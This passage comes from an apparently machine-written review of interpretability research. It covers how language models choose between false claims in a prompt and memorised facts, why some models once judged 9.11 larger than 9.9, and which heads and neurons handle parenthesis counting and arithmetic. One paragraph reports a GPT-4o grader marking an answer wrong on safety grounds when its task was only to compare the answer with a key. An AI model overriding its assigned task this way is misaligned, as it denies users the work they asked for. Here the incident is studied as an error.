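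Pythia-6.9B did better. Only 29% of its prompts contained the answer, and on the rest the intervention raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%. Those answers must have come from the model's weights, so in this model the false word does seem to have outweighed a memorised fact in some cases.

A second reproduction, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), found a different problem. Ortu and colleagues had meant to use only prompts that the model completed correctly when the false statement was absent. 9,137 of the 10,000 Pythia prompts met this condition, but only 5,179 of the GPT-2 prompts did. There was therefore no evidence that GPT-2 could give the right answer to almost half of its prompts. The main result still held on a properly filtered set of 6,098 prompts, where strengthening the two heads raised the share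 of true answers from 5% to 46%.

Ortu and colleagues described a mechanism that recalls facts competing with one that copies from the prompt. The two reproductions support a narrower description for GPT-2, in which some heads copy a word and others suppress the copying, which favours the fact if it is the next most likely word. Campregher and colleagues found that the strengthened heads also suppress true words, which supports this description. Pythia-6.9B behaved similarly. With the attention multiplied by ten, it repeated the true word less than 70% of the time and mostly produced "the" or "also" when it didn't.

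The evidence for competition is good, since some attention heads make a word more likely while others make the same word less likely. But these heads compete over whether to copy a word from the prompt, correct or not. Recalling a memorised fact is a third process, and these experiments offer modest evidence for it in Pythia and less in GPT-2.

A head's effect can depend on the subject matter, however. Campregher and colleagues sorted the prompts by type of answer and found that one head in Pythia-6.9B, L24H5, favoured the false word when the answer was a place and the true word when it was a language. Its average effect over all prompts was close to zero, so a search for heads with a large average effect would have missed it.

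### Other wordings and larger models

If the model gives the false word because it copies it from the first sentence, it should do so less often when the second sentence no longer repeats the first. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". GPT-2 small then gave the true answer 49.8% of the time. Rewording the prompt had about the same effect as strengthening the two heads, though the sets of prompts differed slightly.

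Doing both left only 175 false answers among 4,329 prompts. But true answers rose only to 2,751, or 64%, and the remaining 1,403 replies were neither. Again, suppressing the false word removed it more reliably than it produced the right one.

The word "Redefine" mattered much less. When the researchers replaced it with "Fact Check", GPT-2 gave the true answer even less often, 3.4% of the time instead of 5.0%. "Redefine" doesn't seem to have worked as permission to change the facts, since GPT-2 copied the statement just as readily after words that cast doubt on it.

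The effect of strengthening the heads also depended on the subject area. More than half of the original prompts were about vehicles or computers and electronics, where product names often reveal the answer. With the heads strengthened, true answers outnumbered false ones in those two domains and in internet and telecoms, but false answers were still more common in every other domain.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues couldn't find a small group of heads that controlled which word the model chose. One head strongly favoured the false word, while support for the true word was spread over many heads. Switching off that one head, or strengthening the two that most favoured the true word, only raised true answers from 15% to 22%. The mechanism may be more distributed in this model, or the logit lens may have missed the heads that matter. The researchers also couldn't explain why about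 half of each word's final logit appeared only in the last layer.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the behavioural part of Yu and colleagues' study of capitals on 31 open models of up to 32 billion parameters, and added five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book. Larger models again tended to give the memorised answer more often, though model families differed widely. The effect of a country's frequency appeared in 17 of the 31 models.

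Qwen3-32B, the largest model, showed no frequency effect. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on far more text may store even rare facts firmly, or that their estimates of word frequency don't match its training data. The effect may also have been hard to detect because, with the original question format, the model preferred the memorised capital only 2.1% of the time, which leaves little room for a difference between frequently and rarely mentioned countries.

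Qwen3-32B could still retrieve the correct capitals. When "Of course, the capital of Poland is" followed the same kind of false statement, the model preferred the memorised answer 95.2% of the time. The same change in wording raised Qwen3-14B's rate from 0.0% to 95.0%. The wording therefore determined almost entirely which source these models used. In GPT-2 models, changing the wording shifted the rate by at most 16 percentage points.

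As with the repeated apples, this shows that the models have the knowledge, but not that it was active and outweighed when they answered "London". Fouilhé and colleagues also applied the logit lens and found that the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. That is consistent with competition in the later layers but doesn't identify separate mechanisms.

Some changes to the prompt had the effects expected if the models were copying from it. When the prompt stated the falsehood twice, every Pythia model chose it 85% to 97% of the time. Changing "is London" to "is not London" barely affected the smallest Pythia model but cut in-context answers by 42 percentage points in the largest (12 billion parameters).

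Other changes are harder to explain. Placing about 128 tokens of text on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate at which Pythia-2.8B gave the in-context answer from 29% to 93%. When the same text came before the false statement, the rate was 41%, although one might expect a statement right next to the question to be easier to copy. In several Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, the text on plant cells made the memorised answer more likely.

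Post-training also had no consistent effect. On average across the six kinds of fact, it made Qwen3 models 13 percentage points less likely to give the memorised answer, but made the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 more likely to give it, by 21 points.

Fouilhé and colleagues also asked each model for the facts without any false statement. GPT-2 models and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters never named the right author of a book. These models had no memorised answer for the prompt to outweigh, so their failure to give one when the prompt named a false author is not evidence that they deferred strongly to the prompt. Capitals are a fairer test, because models of at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of them.

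### When recall starts too late to suppress

The studies of GPT-2 located the competition at the last token, where attention heads raise and lower the scores of the candidate words. Research on models that process images suggests that a statement in the prompt can also act earlier, by weakening the model's recall of the memorised fact.

In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave such models a false statement in text, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, then asked about the same subject by name or with a picture. They used only cases where the model could recognise the subject and recall the fact when nothing contradicted it. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave the memorised answer 2% of the time for names and 83% for pictures. Most of the seven models showed gaps in the same direction for some kinds of fact, but Gemma-3-27B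 showed almost none, and no model showed much difference for celebrities' birth years.

Earlier work had found that MLP layers in the first half of a model add related facts to the stream at the positions of a name, and that attention heads later carry the relevant fact to the last token. Paraselli and colleagues therefore examined those positions in three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters:

1. They removed the MLP outputs at the positions of the name or picture, five layers at a time. Removing early or middle layers moved the models strongly toward the prompt's answer for pictures, but much less for names.
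2. They stopped those positions from attending to the false statement. For names, this moved the models toward the memorised answer. Restoring the MLP outputs from the unmodified run undid most of the shift, so most of it had depended on the MLP layers.
3. They took the picture's activations from a late layer, in a run without the false statement, and inserted them at the first layer. Memorised answers then fell close to the rate for names.

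The proposed explanation is that the model recognises a name immediately, so it can connect the name with the false statement before the MLP layers finish retrieving the facts associated with that name, which weakens the retrieval. The model needs more layers to identify a picture, and retrieval has already happened by the time it connects the picture with the statement.

If this is right, one mechanism outweighing another only partly explains why a model answers "Tokyo" to a question about the named tower, because the statement also reduces what recall contributes. The experiments show that retrieval has less influence for names, but not how much of the memorised answer remains in those cases. Finding out would require measuring how strongly the model still represents the true answer when it follows the statement.

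### When following the prompt is correct

Whether any of these results counts as a failure depends on which answer the model should have given. Fouilhé and colleagues give an example from football. Argentina's men were world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model trained before then has memorised an outdated fact. If the prompt reports the result, the model should follow the prompt. But following the prompt is an error if it contains a falsehood and the user wants the truth.

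Most earlier studies used questions about a supplied passage, where the model is supposed to answer from the passage. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the conflict fixed and changed the task. They first identified each model's memorised answer by checking that the model gave it under several phrasings and rejected the alternative. They then wrote passages that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if the memorised answer was that debris from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction would attribute them to the gravity of Mars, and an absurd one to a dance party.

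When told to answer from memory and ignore the passage, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% if the passage agreed with its memorised answer, 33.7% if the passage plausibly contradicted it, and 71.8% if the contradiction was absurd. When told to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 percentage points lower with an absurd passage than with one that agreed with its memorised answer. The model therefore relied too much on the prompt in the first task and too much on memory in the second. Both are errors because the instructions determined which answer was correct. Conflict between the passage and memory made little difference when models only had to extract a sentence from the passage.

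Models that grade other models' answers also make errors of the second kind. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the question was whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the answer key, based on a passage, was "Yes". The graded answer repeated the passage's advice, which included polishing the tooth with sandpaper. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous, although its job was only to compare the answer with the key.

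Explicit instructions can reverse the outcome almost completely in some commercial models. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models on 450 questions about facts of varying fame. The three regimes differ in how the conflict arises:

| Situation | How often GPT-5.5 gave the false answer |
|---|---|
| A false statement comes before the question | 98.4% |
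| The model has already answered, then reads that a new source disagrees | 84.0% |
| The instructions say to use only the document | 100% |
| The instructions say to use its own knowledge because the document may contain errors | 6.1% |

The last two rows come from a subset of 100 questions and make up the third regime, in which the task determines which source the model uses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved much like GPT-5.5, but DeepSeek V3 still gave the false answer 71% of the time when told to use its own knowledge.

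In the second situation, how well known a fact was also mattered. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer for 94.6% of the most obscure facts and 71.0% of the best known. This resembles the frequency effect in Pythia, but the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly when given no document, so in many cases the false statement replaced a wrong answer or a guess rather than a memorised fact. Because the study measured only behaviour, it can't show whether an instruction to rely on memory strengthens recall, weakens copying or does something else.

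Memory can also override an instruction when no fact is in dispute. In Memo-Trap, a test from a contest for tasks that larger models do worse on, a model must complete a well-known phrase with an unfamiliar ending. For example, the prompt may call for a quotation that ends in "heavy" and then begin "Absence makes the heart grow". A model that writes "fonder" is wrong, since it only had to copy the last word from the instruction. Competition between mechanisms may explain the error, but the wrong answer alone doesn't show whether any component was promoting "heavy" at that point. The model may simply have continued the familiar phrase.

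## Irrelevant associations in comparing numbers

Researchers have also blamed familiar associations for models' mistaken claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Bill Yuchen Lin of the Allen Institute and Riley Goodside of Scale AI drew attention to the mistake in July 2024. The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024) names GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the models that made it. Zhang (2024), in *Large language models, not good mathematicians at least present*, reported that eight of twelve popular models got the comparison wrong.

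### How 9.11 can come after 9.8

As a decimal, 9.8 equals 9.80, so it is greater than 9.11. Other notations treat the digits after the separator as a whole number. Liang (2025), in *9.9 vs 9.11*, points out that version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9, and Matthew 9:11 comes after Matthew 9:9. Similarly, September 11 (9/11 in American notation) is later than September 8 (9/8).

Such associations could mislead a model in two ways. They could lead it to apply the wrong ordering rule and compare 11 with 8. Or "9/11" could be so familiar from training text that the model favours it whatever the question. One could tell these apart by asking which of 9.11 and 9.12 is larger. The model would answer 9.12 if it were using the wrong ordering rule, but would tend to answer 9.11 if it were influenced by familiarity.

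*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to tokenisation instead. The model often receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9", then compares the last tokens. This may describe the faulty comparison but doesn't explain why the same model sometimes compares the same numbers correctly. TechNode's *Large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) reported that ChatGPT and the chatbot Kimi corrected themselves when users added "in terms of numerical value".

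### Neurons for Bible verses and September 11

In October 2024, the research lab Transluce released Monitor, a tool for observing and adjusting the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Monitor groups active neurons by topic and flags topics that seem out of place. One demonstration used the comparison of 9.8 with 9.11. According to the summary in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025), the tool mainly flagged groups linked to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses, and turning them down reduced the error rate by 21%.

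Sandoval gives neither the number of prompts nor the starting error rate, and doesn't say whether the 21% fall is relative. If the model initially got half the prompts wrong, a relative fall would leave about 40% wrong, and a fall of 21 percentage points would leave 29%. Either way, many errors would remain after the intervention.

The topics are also uncertain, because a language model named them. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an explainer model to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They report that its descriptions match a human expert's on automated measures of quality. But a neuron that responds strongly to "9:11" in scripture may respond to any pair of numbers with a separator between them. In that case, turning it down would change how the model reads numbers rather than suppress an association with religion.

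Neurons in a closely related model have such mixed uses. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that matter for addition. All the neurons that matter for calculating with months and weekdays are among these 28, as are all but one of those for hours. Neurons labeled "dates" could therefore process numbers more generally.

A user's comment on *Introducing Transluce* describes a similar repair. Llama first said that "berry" has no r's, but correctly answered 2 after the user suppressed neurons linked to Indian cities and currency (the rupee is abbreviated Rs). This is only one question, and the user could have tried many groups of neurons before finding one that gave the right answer.

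Suppression could also improve accuracy without uncovering a correct comparison. If it only made the model less likely to choose the number with more digits, it would help with 9.8 and 9.11 but cause errors with 9.1 and 9.81. A test of the association account therefore needs both kinds of pair.

### Any eight of sixteen heads

Sandoval instead attributes the same model's error to the format of the prompt. When "Q:" came before "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" and "A:" came after it, the model chose 9.11 in all 1,000 runs. When only "Answer:" followed the question, it chose 9.8 in all 1,000 runs. In the model's official chat format, it was wrong 95% of the time.

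Sandoval then copied attention activations from the successful format into the failing "Q:" format. This fixed the answer at layer 10 but not at layers 9 or 11, and copying in the other direction caused the error. Layer 10 has 32 heads, numbered from 0 to 31. Sandoval reports that copying any eight of the sixteen even-numbered heads fixed the answer, but that copying any seven did not, and that copying all sixteen odd-numbered heads had no effect. Sandoval concludes that the even-numbered heads compare numbers, and suggests that transformers may divide work by head number more generally.

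There is much less evidence for this than the counts suggest. Sandoval ran the model at temperature 0, where it always outputs its most probable token. Repeating a prompt should give the same answer every time, so a thousand runs amount to one observation, and an error rate of 95% shouldn't occur. A comparison of other models lists error rates such as 95% and 25% from ten runs each, but ten runs can only give multiples of 10%.

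Sandoval tried five pairs of numbers, and the model failed on only two in the "Q:" format. The intervention corrected the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11 but not that of 10.9 and 10.11. The paper describes this as success on 80% of the pairs, apparently counting the three that the model already compared correctly.

The paper's descriptions of the experiment also conflict. An appendix lists the "Q:" prompt as the format that always succeeds. According to the introduction, the repair needs all 32 heads, but in a later figure single even heads succeed. Testing every set of even heads and every set of odd heads 50 times, as the paper describes, would take more than 6.5 million runs, but the reported totals are about 3,000 trials and four to five hours of computing.

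The copying method also misaligned the prompts, which have different lengths. Sandoval matched them by position from the beginning, but "Q:" shifts every word after it, so activations for one word were copied onto another. This misalignment may be why copying whole layers produced gibberish such as "phpphp". Sandoval instead attributes the gibberish to incompatible representations in the two formats.

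Some of the usual controls are also missing. Sandoval reports no test of mixed sets of even and odd heads, although a separate experiment on eight neurons used randomly chosen neurons and an unrelated question as controls.

### What a head's number can mean

The order of a layer's heads doesn't affect the sum of their outputs. Swapping heads 4 and 5 along with their weights would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The numbering has some meaning in Llama 3.1 8B, because each group of four consecutive heads shares key and value weights, but every group contains two even heads and two odd ones.

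So nothing in the design favours even-numbered heads. If training had made a random half of the 32 heads useful for comparing numbers, the chance of getting exactly the even-numbered ones would be about 1 in 600 million. An error in the code that selects or copies heads is a more plausible explanation for such a perfect split.

Sandoval explains the threshold of eight using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many simpler "features". Each even head supposedly contributes to two or three of five necessary features, so that any eight heads cover all five but no seven do. This can't be right, because if every set of eight covers a feature, at most seven heads fail to contribute to it, and at most one set of seven can miss it. At most five of the 11,440 possible sets of seven could therefore miss at least one feature, so nearly every set of seven should have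 worked.

The feature labels are also weakly supported. Sandoval based them on when features were active and didn't test what the features do. Sandoval labels feature 25523 as a detector of the question-and-answer format in layer 10 and as a feature for processing numbers in layer 13, with about the same 1.5-fold increase in the failing format. Each layer has its own autoencoder and numbering, so features with the same number in different layers needn't be the same feature. Neuronpedia's *LLAMA3.1-8B · 19-LLAMASCOPE-RES-32K · 25523* shows the feature with that number in layer 19, which GPT-4o-mini labelled as relating to organisations, locations and notable figures. These autoencoders were also built for the base model rather than the instruction-tuned version that Sandoval studied.

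### Different rivals for the same error

Llama can choose 9.8 in the "Answer:" format, but this doesn't show that a correct comparison was active when it said 9.11. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) gives related evidence from numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the larger number 55% of the time, while a linear probe on its activations recovered the right choice 95% of the time on new pairs. But the model answered after seeing a worked example, and the probe read activations from a prompt without one, so the correct comparison may have been missing from the runs where the model answered incorrectly.

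*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) reports a similar gap when models compare entities. Models often rank two entities wrongly even when the numerical values they give for each imply the right order. Again, the knowledge of those values may not have been active when the model made the error.

The accounts of the 9.11 error differ on what competes with the correct answer. Transluce blamed neurons for verses and dates, while Sandoval blames features that respond to the prompt's format. Both could be right. When Sandoval examined neurons that respond to "9.11", the most active one had nearly the same activation in the successful format (1.68) as in the chat format (1.80). Such a neuron can't explain why format matters, but it could push the model toward 9.11 in both formats and outweigh the correct answer in only one, and comparing the formats would not reveal this effect. However,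 Sandoval also argues that the right and wrong answers use the same circuit, which would mean that no separate mechanism competes with the correct one.

Neither account shows where in the model the decision happens. Sandoval applied the logit lens and found that, in the format that produces correct answers, the model began to favour the token "9" at layer 25. But both 9.8 and 9.11 begin with "9", so this doesn't show which number the model favours. The two answers first differ two tokens later, where the next token is either "8" or "11".

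Transluce's experiment achieved partial control, while Sandoval's achieved complete control but only for one question. Sandoval's repair may also have supplied the answer. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) used 2,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers to trace how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finds the larger number in a pair. When they copied activations from a run on 60 and 10 into a run on 3 and 10, the model answered 3, because the activations carried the position of the larger number rather than its value. The right answer always comes first in Sandoval's question, so the activations copied there may also have carried only its position. Reversing the numbers in only the failing prompt would test this.

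In Qwen, Hindupur and colleagues found that one head in layer 14 copied information about the first number to the second and mattered far more than the other heads in its layer. Twelve MLP neurons then did much of the comparison. This was a different model comparing whole numbers, but the result doesn't support the idea that the even-numbered heads are interchangeable.

The five pairs allow a rough check of what each kind of association predicts:

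| Pair | Llama's answer in the "Q:" format | Error expected from verse or version order | Error expected from calendar order | Error expected from familiarity with 9/11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right | Yes | No, since 7/85 is not a date | No |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Wrong | Yes | Yes | No |

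Familiarity fits four of the five results, calendar order fits three, and verse order fits two. A simpler rule, that the model fails when one number ends in ".11", fits all five, but with so few pairs that may be a coincidence. The even-heads account does not predict which pairs fail. Sandoval suggests that the repair failed on 10.9 and 10.11 because they are tokenised differently, but Llama 3's tokeniser keeps up to three digits together, so "10" is a single token, like "9".

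No one appears to have independently replicated the even-heads result. Until someone reproduces it with varied numbers, in both orders, and with mixed sets of heads, it is weak evidence for competition and even weaker evidence that heads have different roles depending on their number.

### An error of older models

Leading models no longer make this mistake. In Opper's *Which number is larger?*, an undated poll of AI models, 41 of 48 models chose 9.9 over 9.11, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the wrong answers came from small or old models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, though Llama 3.3 70B was also wrong. In a later poll, Opper's *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 all answered correctly. These polls record only one answer from each model, but they agree with Liang's 2025 tests, where every model chose 9.9.

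Related errors lasted longer. In *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*, a user reported that this version of GPT-5, which answers without a reasoning stage, solved 5.9 = *x* + 5.11 in only 4 of 50 attempts, while three GPT-5 models set to minimal reasoning each solved it in 47 to 50. The weaker version's accuracy rose to about 45% when the prompt was on one line instead of three, and another user found that it could subtract 5.11 from 5.90 but not from 5.9. United Nations University's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* reports that GPT-5 in one mode of Microsoft 365 similarly failed to solve 10.9 = *x* + 10.11, answering −0.21 instead of 0.79.

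Some newer models have made the opposite mistake, treating version numbers as decimals. When Liang asked which version was bigger, 9.9 or 9.11, Gemini 2.5 Pro made this mistake and chose 9.9. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly chose 9.11, but its explanation also confused versions with decimals.

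## A few reliable components among many unreliable ones

Transluce and Sandoval disagreed about which components made Llama favour 9.11, but each pointed to one identifiable group. A logit is a sum of many contributions, which need not divide into two competing groups. Rai and colleagues scored the attention heads and MLP neurons of seven models individually and found that many components promote some answer, but few reliably promote the right one.

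### Four tokens to choose from

All the prompts in the parentheses study follow one template. A comment asks for a program that prints a number, and the model has to finish the line of Python below it. After "print(str(str(454", it should close three parentheses. Each model has a different single token for each run of one to four closing parentheses, so the task is a choice among four tokens. Prompts with the same answer differ only in the three-digit number.

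Every model was almost perfect when the answer was one or two parentheses. Longer runs were harder, and not only for the small models:

| Model | Accuracy on three | Accuracy on four | Heads reliable for one answer | Heads reliable for two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 49% | 0% | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 93% | 0% | 10 | 2 |
| GPT-2 large | 88% | 0% | 18 | 4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 38 | 4 |
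| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 1% | 18 | 2 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 98% | 87% | 27 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 100% | 83% | 23 | 4 |

Rai and colleagues scored a component as correct on a prompt if its direct contribution to the right token's logit was at least as high as its contribution to any of the other three. "Reliable" in the table means correct on at least 70% of the prompts with a given answer. They call a component sound only if it is reliable for two or more answers. This requirement is sensible because a head that always favours three parentheses scores 100% on prompts that need three, even though it counts nothing. Most heads in the table may be like this.

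An MLP neuron can be reliable for at most two answers, because its activation only scales a fixed vector. A positive activation ranks the four parenthesis tokens in one order, and a negative activation reverses it. One neuron in layer 19 of CodeLlama had an average activation of −1.04 when the answer was one parenthesis and 1.29 when it was four, and it favoured the right token in both cases. But when it promotes the token for four parentheses, it also promotes the incorrect token for three.

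Attention heads can vary their output more, because it is not limited to multiples of one vector. Head L30H0 of CodeLlama was right almost 100% of the time for all four answers, while the whole model averaged 96%. This is the study's most striking result, but the score alone is weaker evidence than it looks. If the number in the prompt makes little difference, the hundreds of prompts amount to about four questions. A head that picked one of the four answers at random for each question would have a 1 in 256 chance of getting them all right, so about four of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads would be expected to do so by chance.

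The head's attention gives some support. The head attends mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis is still open, which is "print". But "print" comes before all the parentheses that the model has to count, and the residual stream at a token can't contain information about later tokens. The count must therefore reach the head in some other way, perhaps through the strength of its attention.

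### Accurate but not selective

Rai and colleagues also asked whether components promote a token only when it is right. They counted a token as promoted if the component gave it at least half the logit of its highest-ranked token. Suppose a head adds 5 to the logit of the token for four parentheses and 4 to the logit of the token for three. The head is accurate when the answer is four, but it also counts as promoting three. Some components promoted the right token nearly every time, but none did so selectively, so the models' correct answers must come from small differences between the tokens' total logits, which many components contribute to.

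The lack of selectivity may depend partly on the size of the units. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits weight matrices into smaller pieces and traces the prediction of ">" after "< u , v" to 158 of them. Most appear to specialise in closing delimiters.

How widely a task is spread across heads can also vary with model size. *SMolLM* (2026) describes two tiny networks that write molecules as text and pass it through the same block of four heads eight times. In the larger network, removing one head on the first pass raised bracket errors by 23 percentage points. In the smaller one, no head dominated, and the most important head depended on the random seed used in training. But removing the larger network's whole first pass didn't change its bracket errors, so the damage from removing the one head doesn't show that the network needs it to match brackets.

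### Strengthening the reliable heads

RASteer, Rai and colleagues' correction method, ranks components by the number of answers for which they are reliable, then by a score that combines how often and how selectively they promote the right token. It multiplies the outputs of the top components by a factor between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten of the 1,200 heads raised accuracy from 0% to about 100%, both on prompts that needed three parentheses and on prompts that needed four. Strengthening neurons helped much less, and in GPT-2 XL strengthening sixty of them had no effect on prompts that needed three.

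The intervention strengthened the same heads by the same factor for all four answers. If it had only pushed the model toward longer runs of parentheses, the shorter answers would have become wrong. They stayed correct, so the strengthened heads must carry some information about the number of open parentheses, which is good evidence for presence and control. In GPT-2 medium, strengthening the top heads also brought the model to about 100% accuracy, even though no single head was reliable for both four parentheses and any other number, so the information there seems to lie in the combined output of several heads.

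There is less evidence that the sound and faulty components compete. RASteer strengthens the sound components and leaves the faulty ones alone, so it would work equally well if support for the right answer had merely been too weak to overcome a default. A researcher could test directly whether faulty mechanisms overshadow sound ones by silencing the faulty components and checking whether the right answer emerges without any strengthening.

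Two results complicate the idea of a small reliable group. In Pythia-6.9B, either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads was enough to bring accuracy on four parentheses to about 100%. Strengthening a component can also do harm even when that component is necessary for a calculation. After strengthening ten heads had repaired GPT-2 medium, strengthening five more that matter to the task at earlier token positions cut its accuracy to 4%.

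### Where strengthening didn't help

GPT-2 small never recovered on four parentheses, even with 60 of its 144 heads strengthened. Its only head that is reliable for four is reliable for nothing else, so that head may just have a fixed preference. GPT-2 small may lack a mechanism for four, but GPT-2 medium did better even though it also has only one such head and its top 60 heads scored about the same on selectivity as GPT-2 small's. Rai and colleagues attribute the difference to an "unexplored factor".

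They also tried the method on arithmetic prompts such as "12 + 30 =", strengthening 30 heads. GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% on addition and subtraction and at 17.50% on multiplication. Llama-3-8B, which started between 74% and 88%, gained 6 points on multiplication and at most 2 on the other operations. Pythia-6.9B improved most, from 14.41% to 34.66% on multiplication and from 25.41% to 31.66% on addition.

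Some of the gain on multiplication could come from making easy answers more likely rather than from uncovering a calculation. Both factors and their product ranged from 0 to 500. If the researchers sampled all such pairs equally, about 24% of the products were 0, and about as many questions involved multiplying by 1. In that case, a model that always answered 0 would have beaten the original Pythia.

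GPT-2 XL's scores of zero on addition and subtraction are the study's clearest sign of a missing mechanism. They are not conclusive, because Rai and colleagues strengthened only attention heads, and there is good evidence that MLP neurons produce the answers to sums.

Synthetic data may have exaggerated the method's success, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, strengthening the top 20 heads from the parentheses task raised Llama-2-7B's score from 11.58% to 17.07% and changed the scores of CodeLlama and Pythia by less than one point. The intervention did little harm to general coding but did not reliably improve it.

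### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how Llama-3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J do arithmetic. It found that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP neurons in the second half of the network produce the answer. In Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic performance.

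Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern rather than carrying out the column method that children learn. Many raise the logits of all the answers that fit their pattern. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to a remainder, to particular digits or to two equal operands. Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern, and they call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

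Take their example, 226 − 68 = 158. A neuron can tell that the result ends in 8 from the last digits of the two numbers, without knowing the rest. Suppose that three neurons are active, with invented strengths:

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Total added to logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 168 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
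| 178 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 155 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 188 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

No neuron singles out 158. It wins because it is the only candidate that fits all three patterns.

Nikankin and colleagues tested the account by switching rules off. Setting a rule's neurons to zero lowered accuracy more on sums to which the rule applied than on other sums. On the sums to which it applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%. The model still got most of them right, as expected if several rules support each answer. When the researchers instead removed neurons for several rules that applied to a particular sum, accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons for unrelated rules.

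The tests apply to models that read a number such as 158 as one token. A model that writes one digit at a time might calculate differently.

### Too little support, or too strong a rival

The model can wrongly answer 168 to the invented sum in two ways, which its output alone doesn't distinguish. If the remainder neuron fails to activate, 158, 168 and 178 tie at 1.8, and a tiny contribution from elsewhere can make the model answer 168. If all three neurons work but a fourth wrongly adds 0.9 to 168, the wrong answer wins by 2.7 to 2.4, and removing the fourth neuron restores the right one. Only the second error is a competition in the sense defined at the beginning, because in the first, nearly all the support for 168 comes from the neurons that also support 158.

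To find out why Llama-3-8B gets some sums wrong, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums it got right with 50 it got wrong. They first checked whether the failed sums matched too few neurons, but on average these sums matched more neurons than the correct ones did. However, the neurons' total contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly lower for the failed sums. They conclude that the rules exist but promote the right answer too weakly, either because a neuron stays inactive when its rule applies or because it adds little to the correct token's logit.

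That favours the first kind of error, but it doesn't rule out the second. The comparison measured only the support for the right answer, and a model gives a wrong answer when that answer has more support than the right one. Ruling out the second kind would also require adding up what the same neurons, and all the others, contributed to the number the model gave. Llama-3-8B was right on 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications, so if the sample of failures contained more multiplications, part of the gap may reflect the operation rather than the error.

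The researchers looked for a rival method of arithmetic that the heuristics had displaced earlier in training, but found no sign of one. In saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 onward, removing the neurons that matched a sum always damaged accuracy badly, and removing 25 per layer brought it close to zero.

Strengthening components is therefore a less obvious remedy for arithmetic than for parentheses. Strengthening both the range neuron and the remainder neuron by half boosts every candidate they support, including wrong ones. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that better arithmetic may require changes to training or architecture rather than steering. RASteer's small gains in Llama-3-8B are consistent with this.

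### A correct sum that arrives too late

A model can also fail to use a correct answer that it is able to compute. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, gave four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters short word problems with worked solutions and asked whether the reasoning was valid. A flawed solution might say that 5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 13 apples. The models judged 60% to 99% of such cases correctly. When the final answer repeated the mistake (5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples), accuracy fell to between 3% and 41%. All four models were right every time when asked to complete the same sums themselves.

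Attention heads in the lower and middle layers explain much of the difference. These "consistency heads" attend strongly from the digits of the final answer to matching digits in the sum, so they detect whether the two numbers agree but don't check the addition. A linear probe could reliably decode the correct sum only in the upper layers, after most of the comparison was done.

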